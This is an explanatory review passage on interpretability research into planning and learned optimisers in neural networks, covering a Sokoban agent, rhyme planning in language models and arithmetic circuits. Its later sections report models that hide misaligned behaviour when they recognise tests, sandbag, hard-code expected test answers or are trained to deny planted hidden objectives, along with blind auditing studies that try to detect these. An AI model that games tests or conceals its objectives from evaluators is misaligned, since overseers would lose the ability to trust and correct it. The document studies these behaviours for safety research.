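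They tested pruning by making the negative values at obstacles positive. In one level, this made the network plan a route through a wall. Across a larger set of levels, the change kept the neighbouring step in the plan 85.1 per cent of the time for long-term channels and 48.9 per cent for short-term ones. Negative values in short-term channels also come from the competition between directions, which may explain the lower figure.

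The network was trained on 10 by 10 boards, and on a 40 by 40 level its paths faded before they could join. Knowing how the network extends paths suggested strengthening the extension kernels. The paper's main text reports that multiplying them by 1.4 let the network solve a board of this size, but the appendix gives the successful factor as 1.2 and shows the network stuck in a loop at 1.4. The fix supports the account of how paths grow, although the right factor is uncertain. Too large an increase stops the network from abandoning bad routes.

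Four other networks, trained from different random starting points, had similar path channels and extension kernels. Taufeeque and colleagues still cannot explain how the network decides when to switch between boxes, or why moving the player by one square sometimes changes its route for no good reason.

### Options, evaluation and objective

Hubinger and colleagues define an optimiser as a system that searches among options and scores them using an explicitly represented objective. The table shows what researchers have found about the search and the objective in each of the three networks, with Leela's two kinds of puzzle listed separately.

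| Case | Options considered | Evaluation | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree transformer | One path back from the goal, and fragments from other nodes | Hardly needed, apart from the rule of thumb for long paths | The goal node, which the prompt supplies |
| Leela, solved puzzles | One line, with some evidence of a second | Some heads carry a later move's consequences; how they become a score is unknown | Not found |
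| Leela, forgotten puzzles | The winning line and the move that replaces it | A preference for safety outweighs the winning line | Not found, though the training target favours the winning move |
| Sokoban network | Several partial routes at once | Strength of activation, which obstacles reduce | Boxes on targets, with no direct cost for a long route |

Good moves alone do not show that a network looks ahead. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) describes a language model, trained by reinforcement learning, that chose the best move on a three-by-three board while its written reasoning misdescribed the pieces. The study attributes the model's choices to features of the prompt rather than to an internal search.

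The Sokoban network comes closest to the definition of a mesa-optimiser, and Taufeeque and colleagues call it one. It builds several routes, weakens those that fail and acts on the strongest. It is less clear whether it explicitly represents an objective. The value in a path channel both describes a route and determines whether the network keeps it, and researchers have not found a separate score for a whole plan. Someone who requires an objective that the network could apply to any plan would not accept this as a full example.

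Even so, Taufeeque and colleagues could compare which routes the network favours with which routes training rewarded. Training deducted 0.1 points for every step, so shorter routes scored higher. They started the network with two unfinished routes in its memory, one 13 squares long and the other 7. When each was two squares short of completion, the network chose the longer route. When the longer route was three squares short and the shorter one two, it chose the shorter. The network seems to favour whichever route connects first and most strongly. In ordinary levels this is usually the shorter one, so its behaviour there alone would suggest that it selects routes for being short.

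## Planning ahead in language models

Ordinary text has no exact rules like those of a game, so studies of planning in language models use tasks where a later word limits the choice of earlier ones, such as writing a rhyming couplet. The second line must rhyme with the first and still make sense, and a writer who doesn't think about the rhyme until the last word may find that none fits.

### The rhyme in Claude 3.5 Haiku

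Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". In the attribution graph, features for the sound at the end of "grab it" activated features for two candidate words, "rabbit" and "habit", at the newline token between the two lines. These features later promoted "rabbit" as the last word. The researchers had expected the model to improvise, choosing a rhyme only when it reached the end of the line.

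The researchers tested this by suppressing the "rabbit" and "habit" features and adding a feature for "green", which they had found in another poem. They intervened on one token at a time. The last word changed only when they intervened on the newline, several words before the model produced it.

The planned word also affected the words before it. The "rabbit" features promoted features for comparisons, which helped produce the word "like". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote lines that led to the other candidate, such as "His hunger was a powerful habit".

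Lindsey and colleagues injected the features for "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word 70 per cent of the time. After a first line about moonlight, injecting "green" changed the second line from "Illuminating the peaceful night" to "Upon the meadow's verdant green". The new line makes sense but no longer rhymes, so the injected feature can override the rhyme. The experiment shows how the model uses such a feature once it is present, but not how often the model produces one on its own. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Their transcoder may have missed some, or the model may not always plan.

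Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues repeated the test on Claude Opus 4.6, a later Anthropic model, with a different tool in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026). They trained one copy of the model to describe an activation in words and another to turn the description back into an activation. The description of the activation at the newline mentioned a rabbit. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", converted the original and edited descriptions into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activation at the newline. The model could then write "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse".

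The edit worked only about half the time, and some endings were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that it did not create a fully coherent alternative plan. The experiment still supports the earlier result, because the edit had a causal effect at the same token in another model, without the use of a transcoder.

### Two conditions for a plan

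Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, turned these findings into a definition. A model engages in latent planning if it has an internal representation of a future word or concept that meets two conditions:

- **Forward planning:** the representation causes the model to produce that word or concept later.
- **Backward planning:** the representation also causes the model to write earlier words that prepare for it.

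When a model writes "The capital of Texas is Austin", it might already represent Austin at the word "Texas", and removing this representation might stop it from producing "Austin". That would be forward planning. There would probably be no backward planning, because the model would write "is" whatever the capital was.

Much of the earlier research tested only whether a probe could decode future words from the activations. Decoding satisfies neither condition, because it does not show that the representation causes anything. For example, if a model is counting 0, 2, 4, 6, a probe could probably predict many of its future tokens even though the model needs no plan to count in twos.

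Hanna and Ameisen illustrated the gap by repeating a probing experiment by Zhichen Dong and colleagues. They gave models the first sentence of a story and asked for a second sentence that introduced a new animal. Before Llama-3-8B had written anything, a probe could predict which of four common animals it would choose, with an F1 score of 0.6 to 0.7, where 1 is perfect. The researchers then replaced all the activations at the last token of the prompt with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. In every model they tested, the output switched to that animal in fewer than 10 per cent of cases. The sentences also did little to prepare for a particular animal. For example, one introduced "a small, curious fox", a description that fits many other animals.

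*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) likewise requires causal evidence of planning in addition to decoding. A feature must promote a future token and causally influence whether the model produces it, and changing the feature should also change the tokens in between.

### Choosing an article for a word that comes later

The simplest test of backward planning is whether a model chooses "a" or "an" to suit the word it will write next. After "Someone who handles financial records is", a model has to write "an" if it is going to say "accountant". Hanna and Ameisen gave 458 such descriptions to models from Alibaba's Qwen-3 family. All the models usually wrote "a" where it was right, but the two smallest, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, never wrote "an". The smallest model to choose "an" in more than 80 per cent of the cases that needed it had 14 billion parameters.

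In a second task, models had to write "is" or "are" before a number, after sentences such as "There were 5 dogs but 4 left". The 8-billion-parameter model already did this perfectly. Smaller models often got the number right and the verb wrong, as in "there are 1 dog". They could do the subtraction but did not use its result to choose the verb.

The circuits for the first task contained features for the planned word, such as "accountant", which activated features that promote "an". When the researchers set the planned-word features to zero in cases the model had got right, "an" became less likely. Multiplying the same features by five in cases the model had got wrong made "an" much more likely. Boosting randomly chosen features did not help. The interventions had almost no effect on cases that needed "a", which the models tend to write anyway.

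Boosting the planned-word features also worked in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models, so these models seem to have the same mechanism in a weaker form. They had far fewer of these features active when they failed than when they succeeded.

A feature for "accountant" might promote "an" directly, because the two words often occur together. Hanna and Ameisen tested this by changing the planned-word features while freezing all the others. The effects were much smaller, and boosting the features now hurt as often as it helped. Most of the influence must therefore pass through other features, as the circuit suggests. The model might also treat "an accountant" as a single unit, which is harder to rule out. They think this is unlikely for a phrase such as "is 1 dog", where they found a similar mechanism.

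Planning did not generalise across languages. When choosing between the Spanish articles "el" and "la", even the largest model produced "la" in at most about 60 per cent of the cases where it was correct. Few planned-word features were active, and changing them had little effect.

### A late search for a rhyme

Hanna and Ameisen then gave the Qwen-3 models 985 first lines of couplets. The 14-billion-parameter model rhymed correctly about 60 per cent of the time, but its circuit differed from the one in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The Qwen model wrote most of the second line without using the rhyme. Near the end of that line, features that detect an approaching line ending made the model attend to the end of the first line and retrieve features for the sound it had to match.

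To test for forward planning, the researchers suppressed the sound features at the end of the first line and added those from another couplet. The larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40 per cent of the time, so the representation of the sound affects a word several tokens later.

The test for backward planning compared a second line written while the model was steered towards a new rhyme with one written without steering. The last word of each line was removed, and the model completed both while being steered towards the new rhyme. If the earlier words of the steered line had been chosen to lead up to that rhyme, the model should have produced it more often after that line. It produced the rhyme about equally often after either line, so the models had the rhyme sound as a target but did little earlier in the line to prepare for it.

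In a small minority of couplets, however, the larger models had features for a specific word before they produced it, such as "night" before "in the night". When the researchers activated these features during ordinary stories, the models sometimes adapted the surrounding phrase to fit the word. This looks like planning a few words ahead, but the effect depended heavily on how strongly the researchers activated the features.

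### Information at the newline that most models do not use

Claude 3.5 Haiku and Qwen-3 also seem to store the rhyme at different positions. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) looked for the rhyme in 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, with up to 70 billion parameters. They trained probes to predict the rhyming word from activations at the newline, about eight tokens before the model produced it. In ordinary text, a probe predicting that far ahead did no better than guessing from word frequencies. In couplets, the probes did much better, and in the larger models they did better at the newline than at the first word of the new line. For Gemma-3, this advantage grew from 11 percentage points at 1 billion parameters to 38 at 27 billion.

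The researchers then used activation patching to test whether the models used this information. They took pairs of prompts with different rhymes, such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright" and the same line ending in "fear". While the model ran on the first prompt, they inserted activations from the second and checked whether the line it generated rhymed with "fear". Patching the newline at every layer produced the other rhyme 67 per cent of the time in Gemma-3-27B, but at most 7 per cent in the other 13 models. Patching the last word of the first line worked in nearly all the models.

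In Gemma-3-27B, patching the last word worked in early layers but became much less effective around layer 30 of 62. At about the same depth, patching the newline began to work, peaking at 63 per cent at layer 33.

Ma and Rui traced this change to attention heads that attend from the newline to the last word. Replacing the outputs of the three heads with the most attention to that word did almost nothing. Replacing the outputs of five heads, all in layers 28 and 30, produced the other rhyme 46 per cent of the time. A stricter test changed only the information these heads had read from the last word. It produced the other rhyme 57 per cent of the time, about 90 per cent of the effect of replacing the whole activation at the best layer. Replacing the outputs of random sets of heads or of MLP layers had no effect.

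These percentages come from only five pairs of prompts, with 20 completions for each. At layer 33 the success rate ranged from 40 to 90 per cent across pairs. Both numbers in the 90 per cent ratio are therefore uncertain, and the researchers' interval for the ratio extends above 100 per cent. The researchers also tried other numbers of heads, and five scored best. The contrast between Gemma-3-27B and the other models is better supported, because it appeared again when the researchers steered the three largest models with average activations from a much larger set of lines. However, they counted only the final rhymes, so they did not test whether the plan shaped the words leading up to them.

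### Why another study finds planning in every model

In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) tested 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters and reached the much broader conclusion that implicit planning is a universal mechanism. To change a rhyme, they subtracted the average activation for lines with one rhyme from the average for lines with another, multiplied the difference by 1.5 and added the result to the activation at a single token. In every model, this made the second line more likely to end in the new rhyme.

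Much of the disagreement comes from where the researchers intervened. Steering worked in all the models at the last word of the first line, but had a pronounced effect at the newline only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B. Steering at the last word cannot distinguish planning from a late search, because it changes the word that the model has to rhyme with. A model that improvises, looking back at that word only when it needs a rhyme, would also respond. Ma and Rui got similar results at the last word but described the models as conditioning on the rhyme word. Both studies found that Gemma3 27B uses the newline.

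The studies also tested backward planning differently. Maar and colleagues removed the first line of a finished couplet and the last word of the second, then had the model complete the second line again. They checked, for example, whether "And stood for years, enduring every" would again lead to a word that rhymes with "brick". The models recovered the right rhyme more often than chance, so the earlier words did contain some preparation for it. But this is an easier test than testing whether a steered line suits a new rhyme better than an unsteered one, because a model that looked up the rhyme only near the end of the line could still adapt its last few words and beat chance. Hanna and Ameisen, by contrast, kept steering the model while it finished the line, which may have produced the rhyme regardless of the preceding words and hidden some preparation.

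Maar and colleagues measured whether steering a model towards a different answer shifted the proportions of "a" and "an", and it did in all 23 models. Hanna and Ameisen required a model to choose the right article without help, which most of theirs could not do. These results are compatible, since boosting planned-word features also helped some of the models that failed on their own. Maar and colleagues also used easy questions and showed the models two example answers, each with its article.

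In *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin (2026) steered four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters at the newline, using features for a particular word. The effect was strong but brief. The models wrote 8,640 lines with and without steering. Among the lines where Jacopin suppressed the old rhyme and injected a new word, the injected word appeared in 1,545 and was the first word in 1,540 of them. One typical line, "Around the beach he soon found out", began with the injected "around" but kept the original rhyme.

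These features came from small transcoders, and Jacopin had selected them for the words they promote, so they might represent plans poorly. A second test on Gemma 2 2B avoided this problem by replacing the newline's whole activation at every layer. The new rhyme appeared in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement, not a significant difference. Jacopin treats the result as a limit on where the finding in Claude 3.5 Haiku applies, not a refutation of it.

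| Study | Models | Main test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maar and colleagues | 23, with 1 to 32 billion parameters | Steering at the most effective position changes the ending, and the words before it are affected | Met by all |
| Hanna and Ameisen | Qwen-3, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters | A planned word changes the ending and prepares for it | Met for articles, reliably only at 14 billion; little preparation in couplets |
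| Ma and Rui | 14, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters | Replacing the newline's activation changes the rhyme | Met only by Gemma-3-27B |
| Jacopin | Four, with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters | Intervening at the newline changes the rhyme | Not met |

Size alone does not explain these results, because Llama-3.1-70B did not use the newline and Gemma2 9B did. The models that use the newline can also plan without it. Gemma3 27B still planned well when Maar and colleagues stopped it from attending to only one of the newline and the last word, and failed only when they blocked both. An experiment at one token may therefore miss a model's plan.

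In Gemma2 9B, two attention heads read from both positions throughout the second line, but they usually affected the next word only towards the end of the line. In four couplets, replacing these heads' outputs with those they had under steering recovered 59 to 93 per cent of the steering's effect on the choice of next word. This is backward planning because the heads influence words before the rhyme.

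### A planned word and a learned optimiser

A model that plans a word represents a target and uses it to choose earlier words. A learned optimiser would also have to search among alternatives and score them. The closest example is the couplet about the carrot, where "rabbit" and "habit" were both active before the line began. But the rhyme sound may simply activate the words associated with it, and the model may then use the most active one. Nobody has found a quantity in the model that tracks how good a line each word would allow, or shown that changing it changes the choice. The Sokoban network, by contrast, extends several routes and weakens those that meet obstacles.

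Sion (2026), in *Before the Choice*, makes a similar distinction between representing possible futures, computing them and using them to choose. Deliberation requires more, since it can involve examining, evaluating and comparing candidate outcomes. Sion used a probe to try to decode the paths that a language model had not chosen in simple symbolic environments. In the best-controlled version, the probe was right 52.1 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. A failed probe does not show that the information is absent, and Sion mentions another group that did find information about unused correct continuations. Even a successful probe would not show that the model had compared the alternatives.

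The known mechanisms also differ between tasks. Maar and colleagues found that the heads carrying rhyme information contributed little to answering questions, and Hanna and Ameisen found separate mechanisms for articles and couplets. They describe the models' planning abilities as piecemeal. We would expect these findings if training had added a solution for each common problem, and they show no sign of a general search procedure that the model applies to all of them.

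Hanna and Ameisen suggest that ordinary pretraining may do little to encourage planning. When a model learns to predict "accountant", the training text has already supplied "an", so this prediction isn't harmed if the model would have written "a". Reinforcement learning on a model's own outputs provides no such correction, so an early mistake affects everything that follows. They therefore expect that it may encourage more planning, but they have not tested this.

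## Detecting a learned optimiser that nobody specified in advance

Researchers who looked for planned rhymes in language models knew what kind of word to look for and roughly where it would appear in the text. Someone checking a new model for a learned optimiser may not know the optimiser's objective, what options it compares or which prompts activate it.

### Three detection tasks

An optimiser is easiest to confirm when theory predicts it. Von Oswald and colleagues knew exactly what gradient descent would predict, so they could check their trained networks against it.

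An optimiser is harder to locate when researchers know the right answers but not the algorithm. Nobody could write down in advance how Leela's network chooses a chess move, but Jenner and colleagues had the winning line for each puzzle, so they knew which later move to look for. They also had a much weaker network for comparison.

The hardest task is to discover an unknown optimiser in a general model, where researchers have almost none of this help.

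| Task | Example | Hypothesis | Reference solution | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirm | Gradient descent on examples in the prompt | A formula for each step | The least-squares answer | Known algorithms run on the same data |
| Locate | Look-ahead in chess | A later move affects the present one | The winning line | A weaker network and altered positions |
| Discover | An unknown objective in a language model | None | None | At best, an earlier version of the model |

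An earlier version is a poor comparison, because further training changes many things at once and an optimiser would be only one of them.

Sharkey and colleagues distinguish between starting with a network's components and asking what role each plays, and starting with a role and looking for the components that play it. The studies of regression and chess started with a role. To discover an unknown optimiser, researchers could start with the components, but they would have to recognise a search process without knowing what it searches for. They could instead look for anything that plays the general role of an optimiser, but they disagree about what that role is.

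### What should count as an optimiser

Researchers disagree about whether the regression networks of von Oswald and colleagues contain learned optimisers. On a broad reading of Hubinger and colleagues' definition, they do. The options are the possible inner models, the objective is the squared error on the examples in the prompt, and each layer reduces that error. Supporters of this reading point out that gradient descent on a network's weights doesn't plan or seek power either, but is still called an optimiser. Fitting a line to data is harmless, but they think the result matters for safety because training seems to have produced an internal optimisation algorithm. Sceptics had argued that training would not favour one because it would use the network inefficiently.

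Critics reply that these networks do not explicitly represent an objective, because their weights fix the calculation for one particular error measure. In the earlier example with pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), the first gradient of the squared error was −10. For the absolute error, only the sign of each error would count, and the gradient would be −(1 + 2) = −3. A linear attention layer built to use the squared-error gradient has no setting that would make it use the absolute-error gradient instead. On this view, an optimiser must be able to pursue a different objective if given one, because otherwise any program would count as an optimiser of whatever it does.

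This requirement also has unclear cases, such as a network that switches between three error measures depending on the prompt, or one that needs a change to a single internal parameter. Supporters of the requirement accept that there may be no sharp cutoff.

Other critics accept that the networks optimise something but say that the danger depends on the objective. Least-squares fitting scores inner models by how well they match numbers already in the prompt, whereas a system that chooses actions by their predicted effects on the world could find that avoiding correction helps it reach its goal. Deceptive alignment requires an objective about the world, so these critics worry only about systems that have one.

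The two sides mostly agree about what the regression networks do, but they define optimisation differently, and the definition determines what a detector has to find. A detector for any internal optimisation would flag every model that fits a line to the numbers in its prompt, which is little evidence that a model is dangerous. Optimisation in the narrower sense is more relevant to safety but much harder to detect, because a researcher would have to find predicted consequences inside the model and show that it uses them to choose its actions. The Sokoban network comes closer to this than the regression networks do, although the consequences it deals with are limited to boxes and walls.

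### Whether there is a compact algorithm to find

Researchers looking for an optimiser usually assume that the network contains a procedure compact enough to recognise. But some expect trained networks to work more like a chess grandmaster with one second to move, who calculates little in the moment and relies on intuitions formed over years of calculation. A transformer cannot run the same layer repeatedly within one pass, so it needs a separate copy of a repeated step in each layer that uses it. The network might make better use of this space by storing many specialised shortcuts.

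Other researchers think a large network could have room for the copies if a general search procedure improved its predictions on many tasks. The tree-climbing transformer that Brinkmann and colleagues studied did learn the same operation in several layers, though it was trained on only one task.

Arithmetic is a useful test because compact algorithms for it certainly exist. One is the trigonometric method that Nanda and colleagues found in a network trained on modular addition. Several kinds of evidence support their finding. The sines and cosines at the method's five frequencies give ten directions, which account for nearly all of the matrix that turns neuron activations into logits. Most neurons also follow a simple formula with a single frequency. When the researchers replaced the network's logits with those the method predicts, the loss on unseen pairs fell to about a fifth of its original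 value.

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, found a much less tidy mechanism in language models. They gave Meta's Llama3-8B problems such as "226 − 68 =", with numbers up to 1,000. A few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the last position, where MLP layers in the second half of the network produce the answer. For each of the four basic operations, about 200 neurons in each of these layers were enough to get most answers right.

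Nikankin and colleagues classified 91 per cent of these neurons by the kinds of problem that activate them. One is active for subtractions with results between 150 and 180, and raises the logits of numbers in that range. If a second neuron raised the logits of numbers ending in 8, and a third raised those of numbers from 140 to 165, the right answer, 158, would be the only number whose logit all three raised. The researchers call this kind of mechanism a "bag of heuristics".

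They tested it by removing all the neurons for one heuristic. Accuracy started at about 95 per cent and fell by an average of 29 percentage points on problems where the heuristic applied, more than on other problems. They could also predict from a problem's numbers which neurons mattered for it. In another model, Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 of these neurons per layer reduced accuracy almost to zero at every stage of training they examined. They found no sign that the model had used a different method earlier in training.

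*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) reports that three language models represent each number as a point on a helix, which combines a straight line with several circles. MLP layers combine the helices for two numbers into the helix for their sum, and later layers convert the result into logits. At some layers, a nine-parameter formula described the activations better than a standard 27-dimensional statistical summary.

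These accounts may partly describe the same mechanism at different levels. A neuron that reads one of the circles could respond to every sum ending in 8, and a researcher who studied only that neuron might classify it as a heuristic. Nikankin and colleagues argue that periodic features are only part of a wider mechanism, which must also handle the other operations. They acknowledge that they chose the types of heuristic themselves, so their categories may not match the ones the model uses.

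The choice of mathematical tool can also hide a compact algorithm. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that a network performing modular multiplication converts it into addition. Earlier analyses used a transform suited to addition and found that networks used nearly every frequency, which suggested that they had no simple method. With a transform suited to multiplication, only a few frequencies remain. The conversion works by adding exponents. For instance, the powers of 3 modulo 7 are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1. Since 2 is the second power and 6 is the third, the network can multiply them by adding 2 and 3 and looking up the fifth power. This gives 5, which is 12 modulo 7.

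Which method a model learns can depend on details of its training. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that models trained on addition learn circular representations of numbers when each number spans several tokens. When each number is a single token, what they learn depends on the training algorithm. Different settings also led to different circuits in modular addition, although *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that these circuits share one abstract algorithm.

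A learned search process could be just as hard to recognise. Its parts might look like separate heuristics, and a tool might miss a compact procedure that does exist. Testing whether a model uses the same parts for related tasks would help. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) applies this test to arithmetic, comparing the neurons a model uses when the same calculation appears as symbols, as a word problem and as code. For planning, researchers who expect heuristics predict that a language model would use different circuits to choose moves in chess and in Go. One search method could handle both games, so finding a shared circuit would be evidence against the heuristic view.

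### Why finding nothing is weak evidence

An optimiser may be active on only a small share of prompts. If that share is p, and a researcher examines n prompts chosen at random, the chance of missing it every time is

(1 − p)^n

If a learned optimiser is active on one prompt in 10,000, a sample of 1,000 prompts would miss it about 90 per cent of the time, and a sample of 10,000 would miss it 37 per cent of the time. Reducing the risk of missing it to 5 per cent takes about 30,000 prompts. In general, a researcher who finds nothing in n prompts can be 95 per cent confident only that the share of prompts on which a learned optimiser is active is below about 3/n.

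At two hours per attribution graph, one person would need about 30 years to read the graphs for 30,000 prompts. The figure of 30,000 also assumes that the method always detects the optimiser when it is active. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried. If a quarter is also the chance of noticing the optimiser, 30,000 prompts would miss it 47 per cent of the time. More prompts would help only if the failures were random, because a method that cannot represent this kind of mechanism will miss it on every prompt.

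Random sampling works poorly if only a particular trigger activates the mechanism. A model might pursue a different objective only when the prompt contains a certain phrase, or only when the model classifies the prompt as not being a test. In the second case, test prompts might never reveal the objective, even if the model often pursues it in ordinary use.

Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes a case in which a model's ability to recognise tests hid misaligned behaviour. On Anthropic's usual alignment tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of misaligned behaviour dropped to 0 per cent. The model had become much better at recognising tests and chose the most ethical action when it did. When the researchers subtracted a direction for awareness of being tested from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8 per cent. This intervention can have side effects, so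 8 per cent may not be the true rate either, but the original result was clearly too reassuring. The tests measured behaviour, but a circuit analysis using the same prompts might also have missed the problem, because it can only trace what the model computes on those prompts.

Every explanation also leaves something out. For modular addition, Nanda and colleagues could test every input, so they could show that what their formula left out was harmless. Nobody can do this with a language model, where a part that contributes little on the tested prompts could determine the output on others. Finding a satisfactory circuit without an optimiser would not rule one out either, since a different circuit might explain the same behaviour equally well.

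A positive finding is much easier to check than a negative one. If a researcher finds an objective represented in the model and changing it redirects the model's choices, a few good examples are enough to show that the mechanism exists.

### Blind tests with planted behaviours

Researchers can measure how often their methods miss a hidden property by planting one in a model and asking others to find it. In a 2025 test by Marks and colleagues, three of four teams detected a model's hidden objective, which was to exploit flaws in how it was rewarded. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a team looking for models that hid their abilities classified only one of five correctly, and two when it was also allowed to train them.

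Tests with human teams are hard to repeat, because people who know the answer can't take part again. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the teams with an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests. They trained some versions on example conversations and others on documents describing the behaviour, and also trained all of them to be less likely to admit it. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It then made ten guesses, and succeeded if any of them was right.

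| Tool added to ordinary conversation | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Many text fragments for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Many prompts that make the model write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Many forced openings for the model's answers | 51.6% |
| Results from another auditing agent | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three most successful tools use a second model to write large numbers of inputs and need no access to the target's activations. Tools that read or change activations helped less. On models that had learned from documents and received the weaker training against confession, these tools raised the success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on average, but they lowered it by more than 3 percentage points on models with the stronger training.

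Internal evidence sometimes helped. The agent discovered one model's scepticism of AI regulation in only one of 16 attempts with conversation alone. It succeeded in eight when given a sparse autoencoder, which splits activations into features much as a transcoder does for MLP outputs. Two of the tools that only generate inputs did better, with 15 successes each.

In another case, the sparse autoencoder revealed relevant features, but the agent did not form the right hypothesis from them. The model had learned to write programs that hard-coded the expected test answers instead of solving the problem. Features for the input and output formats of programming competitions were active, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code.

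*AuditBench* did not include circuit tracing among its tools, so its results do not show whether circuit tracing would have helped. A sparse autoencoder shows which features are active, while circuit tracing would also show what they affect. Google DeepMind credits sparse autoencoders with helping to extract a hidden goal, but that did not involve tracing a circuit either.

Even a perfect score would not show that these methods can detect a learned optimiser, because a model can flatter its users without comparing options or predicting consequences. The agent also knew that each model had a planted behaviour, whereas someone checking a new model would not know whether there was anything to find. Sheshadri and colleagues note that fine-tuning for a narrow behaviour changes a small, interpretable part of a model's representations. An objective that formed gradually in ordinary training might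 be more spread out and harder to find.

### How much understanding to aim for

The most ambitious hope for interpretability is a general check that could establish what a model is trying to do without relying on what it says. The idea is that a deceptive model could give all the right answers, but the computation that produced them would be harder to disguise.

*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, a 2025 essay by Leo Gao of OpenAI, defends the goal of understanding networks fully. Gao compares this to using a debugger instead of print statements, which reveal only a few facts at a time and can mislead. Full understanding would matter most when two explanations predict the same behaviour, as they do when a model might be scheming. It could also show why a safety method works, and therefore whether it will keep working on later systems. Gao concedes that every existing technique scores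 zero on the strictest measures of understanding researchers can devise.

The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* gives an idea of how much work remains. Its test models perform algorithmic tasks and have only 8 to 1,408 parameters, but according to *AlgZoo*, the field is still not close to fully understanding them.

One reply to Gao's essay argues that no one could fully understand a model, even in principle, because models absorb more of the world's detail than a person could hold in mind. Answering a single question about a model with certainty would be no easier, because it would require ruling out hidden structure anywhere in the network that could change the answer. Researchers can still make less certain arguments, but self-repair and attention heads that work against the right answer make even these unreliable in practice.

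Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in December 2025 that it had given up near-complete reverse engineering as its main aim. It now chooses problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI and measures progress on tasks with clear results, such as finding a hidden goal that other researchers have planted. It also tries the simplest methods first. Its main example is the test-awareness experiment, where the best method was a direction computed from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and the researchers did not need to understand how the model recognised tests. The team still regards full reverse engineering as one reasonable bet among several.

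A critic replying to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objects that important discoveries usually come from curiosity, and that their uses are almost impossible to foresee. Newton, for example, could not have foreseen how mechanics would change the world. The pragmatic approach also has a weakness specific to learned optimisers, because it needs a task with a known answer. Researchers can therefore measure how well a method finds the kinds of objective they thought to plant, but not how well it finds others.

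A different proposal is to look for objectives directly, without first understanding the rest of the network. One researcher tried this on a small agent trained by reinforcement learning. The agent trained on one reward until it knew its environment well, then on a different reward. The change in its weights during the second stage should mostly reflect its new objective, so subtracting that change from the original agent's weights should make it avoid what the second reward encouraged. After brief retraining to restore its abilities, the agent showed no tendency to avoid it. The second stage had probably changed the agent's skills as well as any objective, and reversing a change in weights need not reverse its effect. Averaging over many different rewards might cancel out some of the unrelated changes.

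The method also assumes that the agent stores an objective somewhere. The agent might instead have a collection of habits that each apply in certain situations, or rely on a cue in its surroundings to determine what to pursue.
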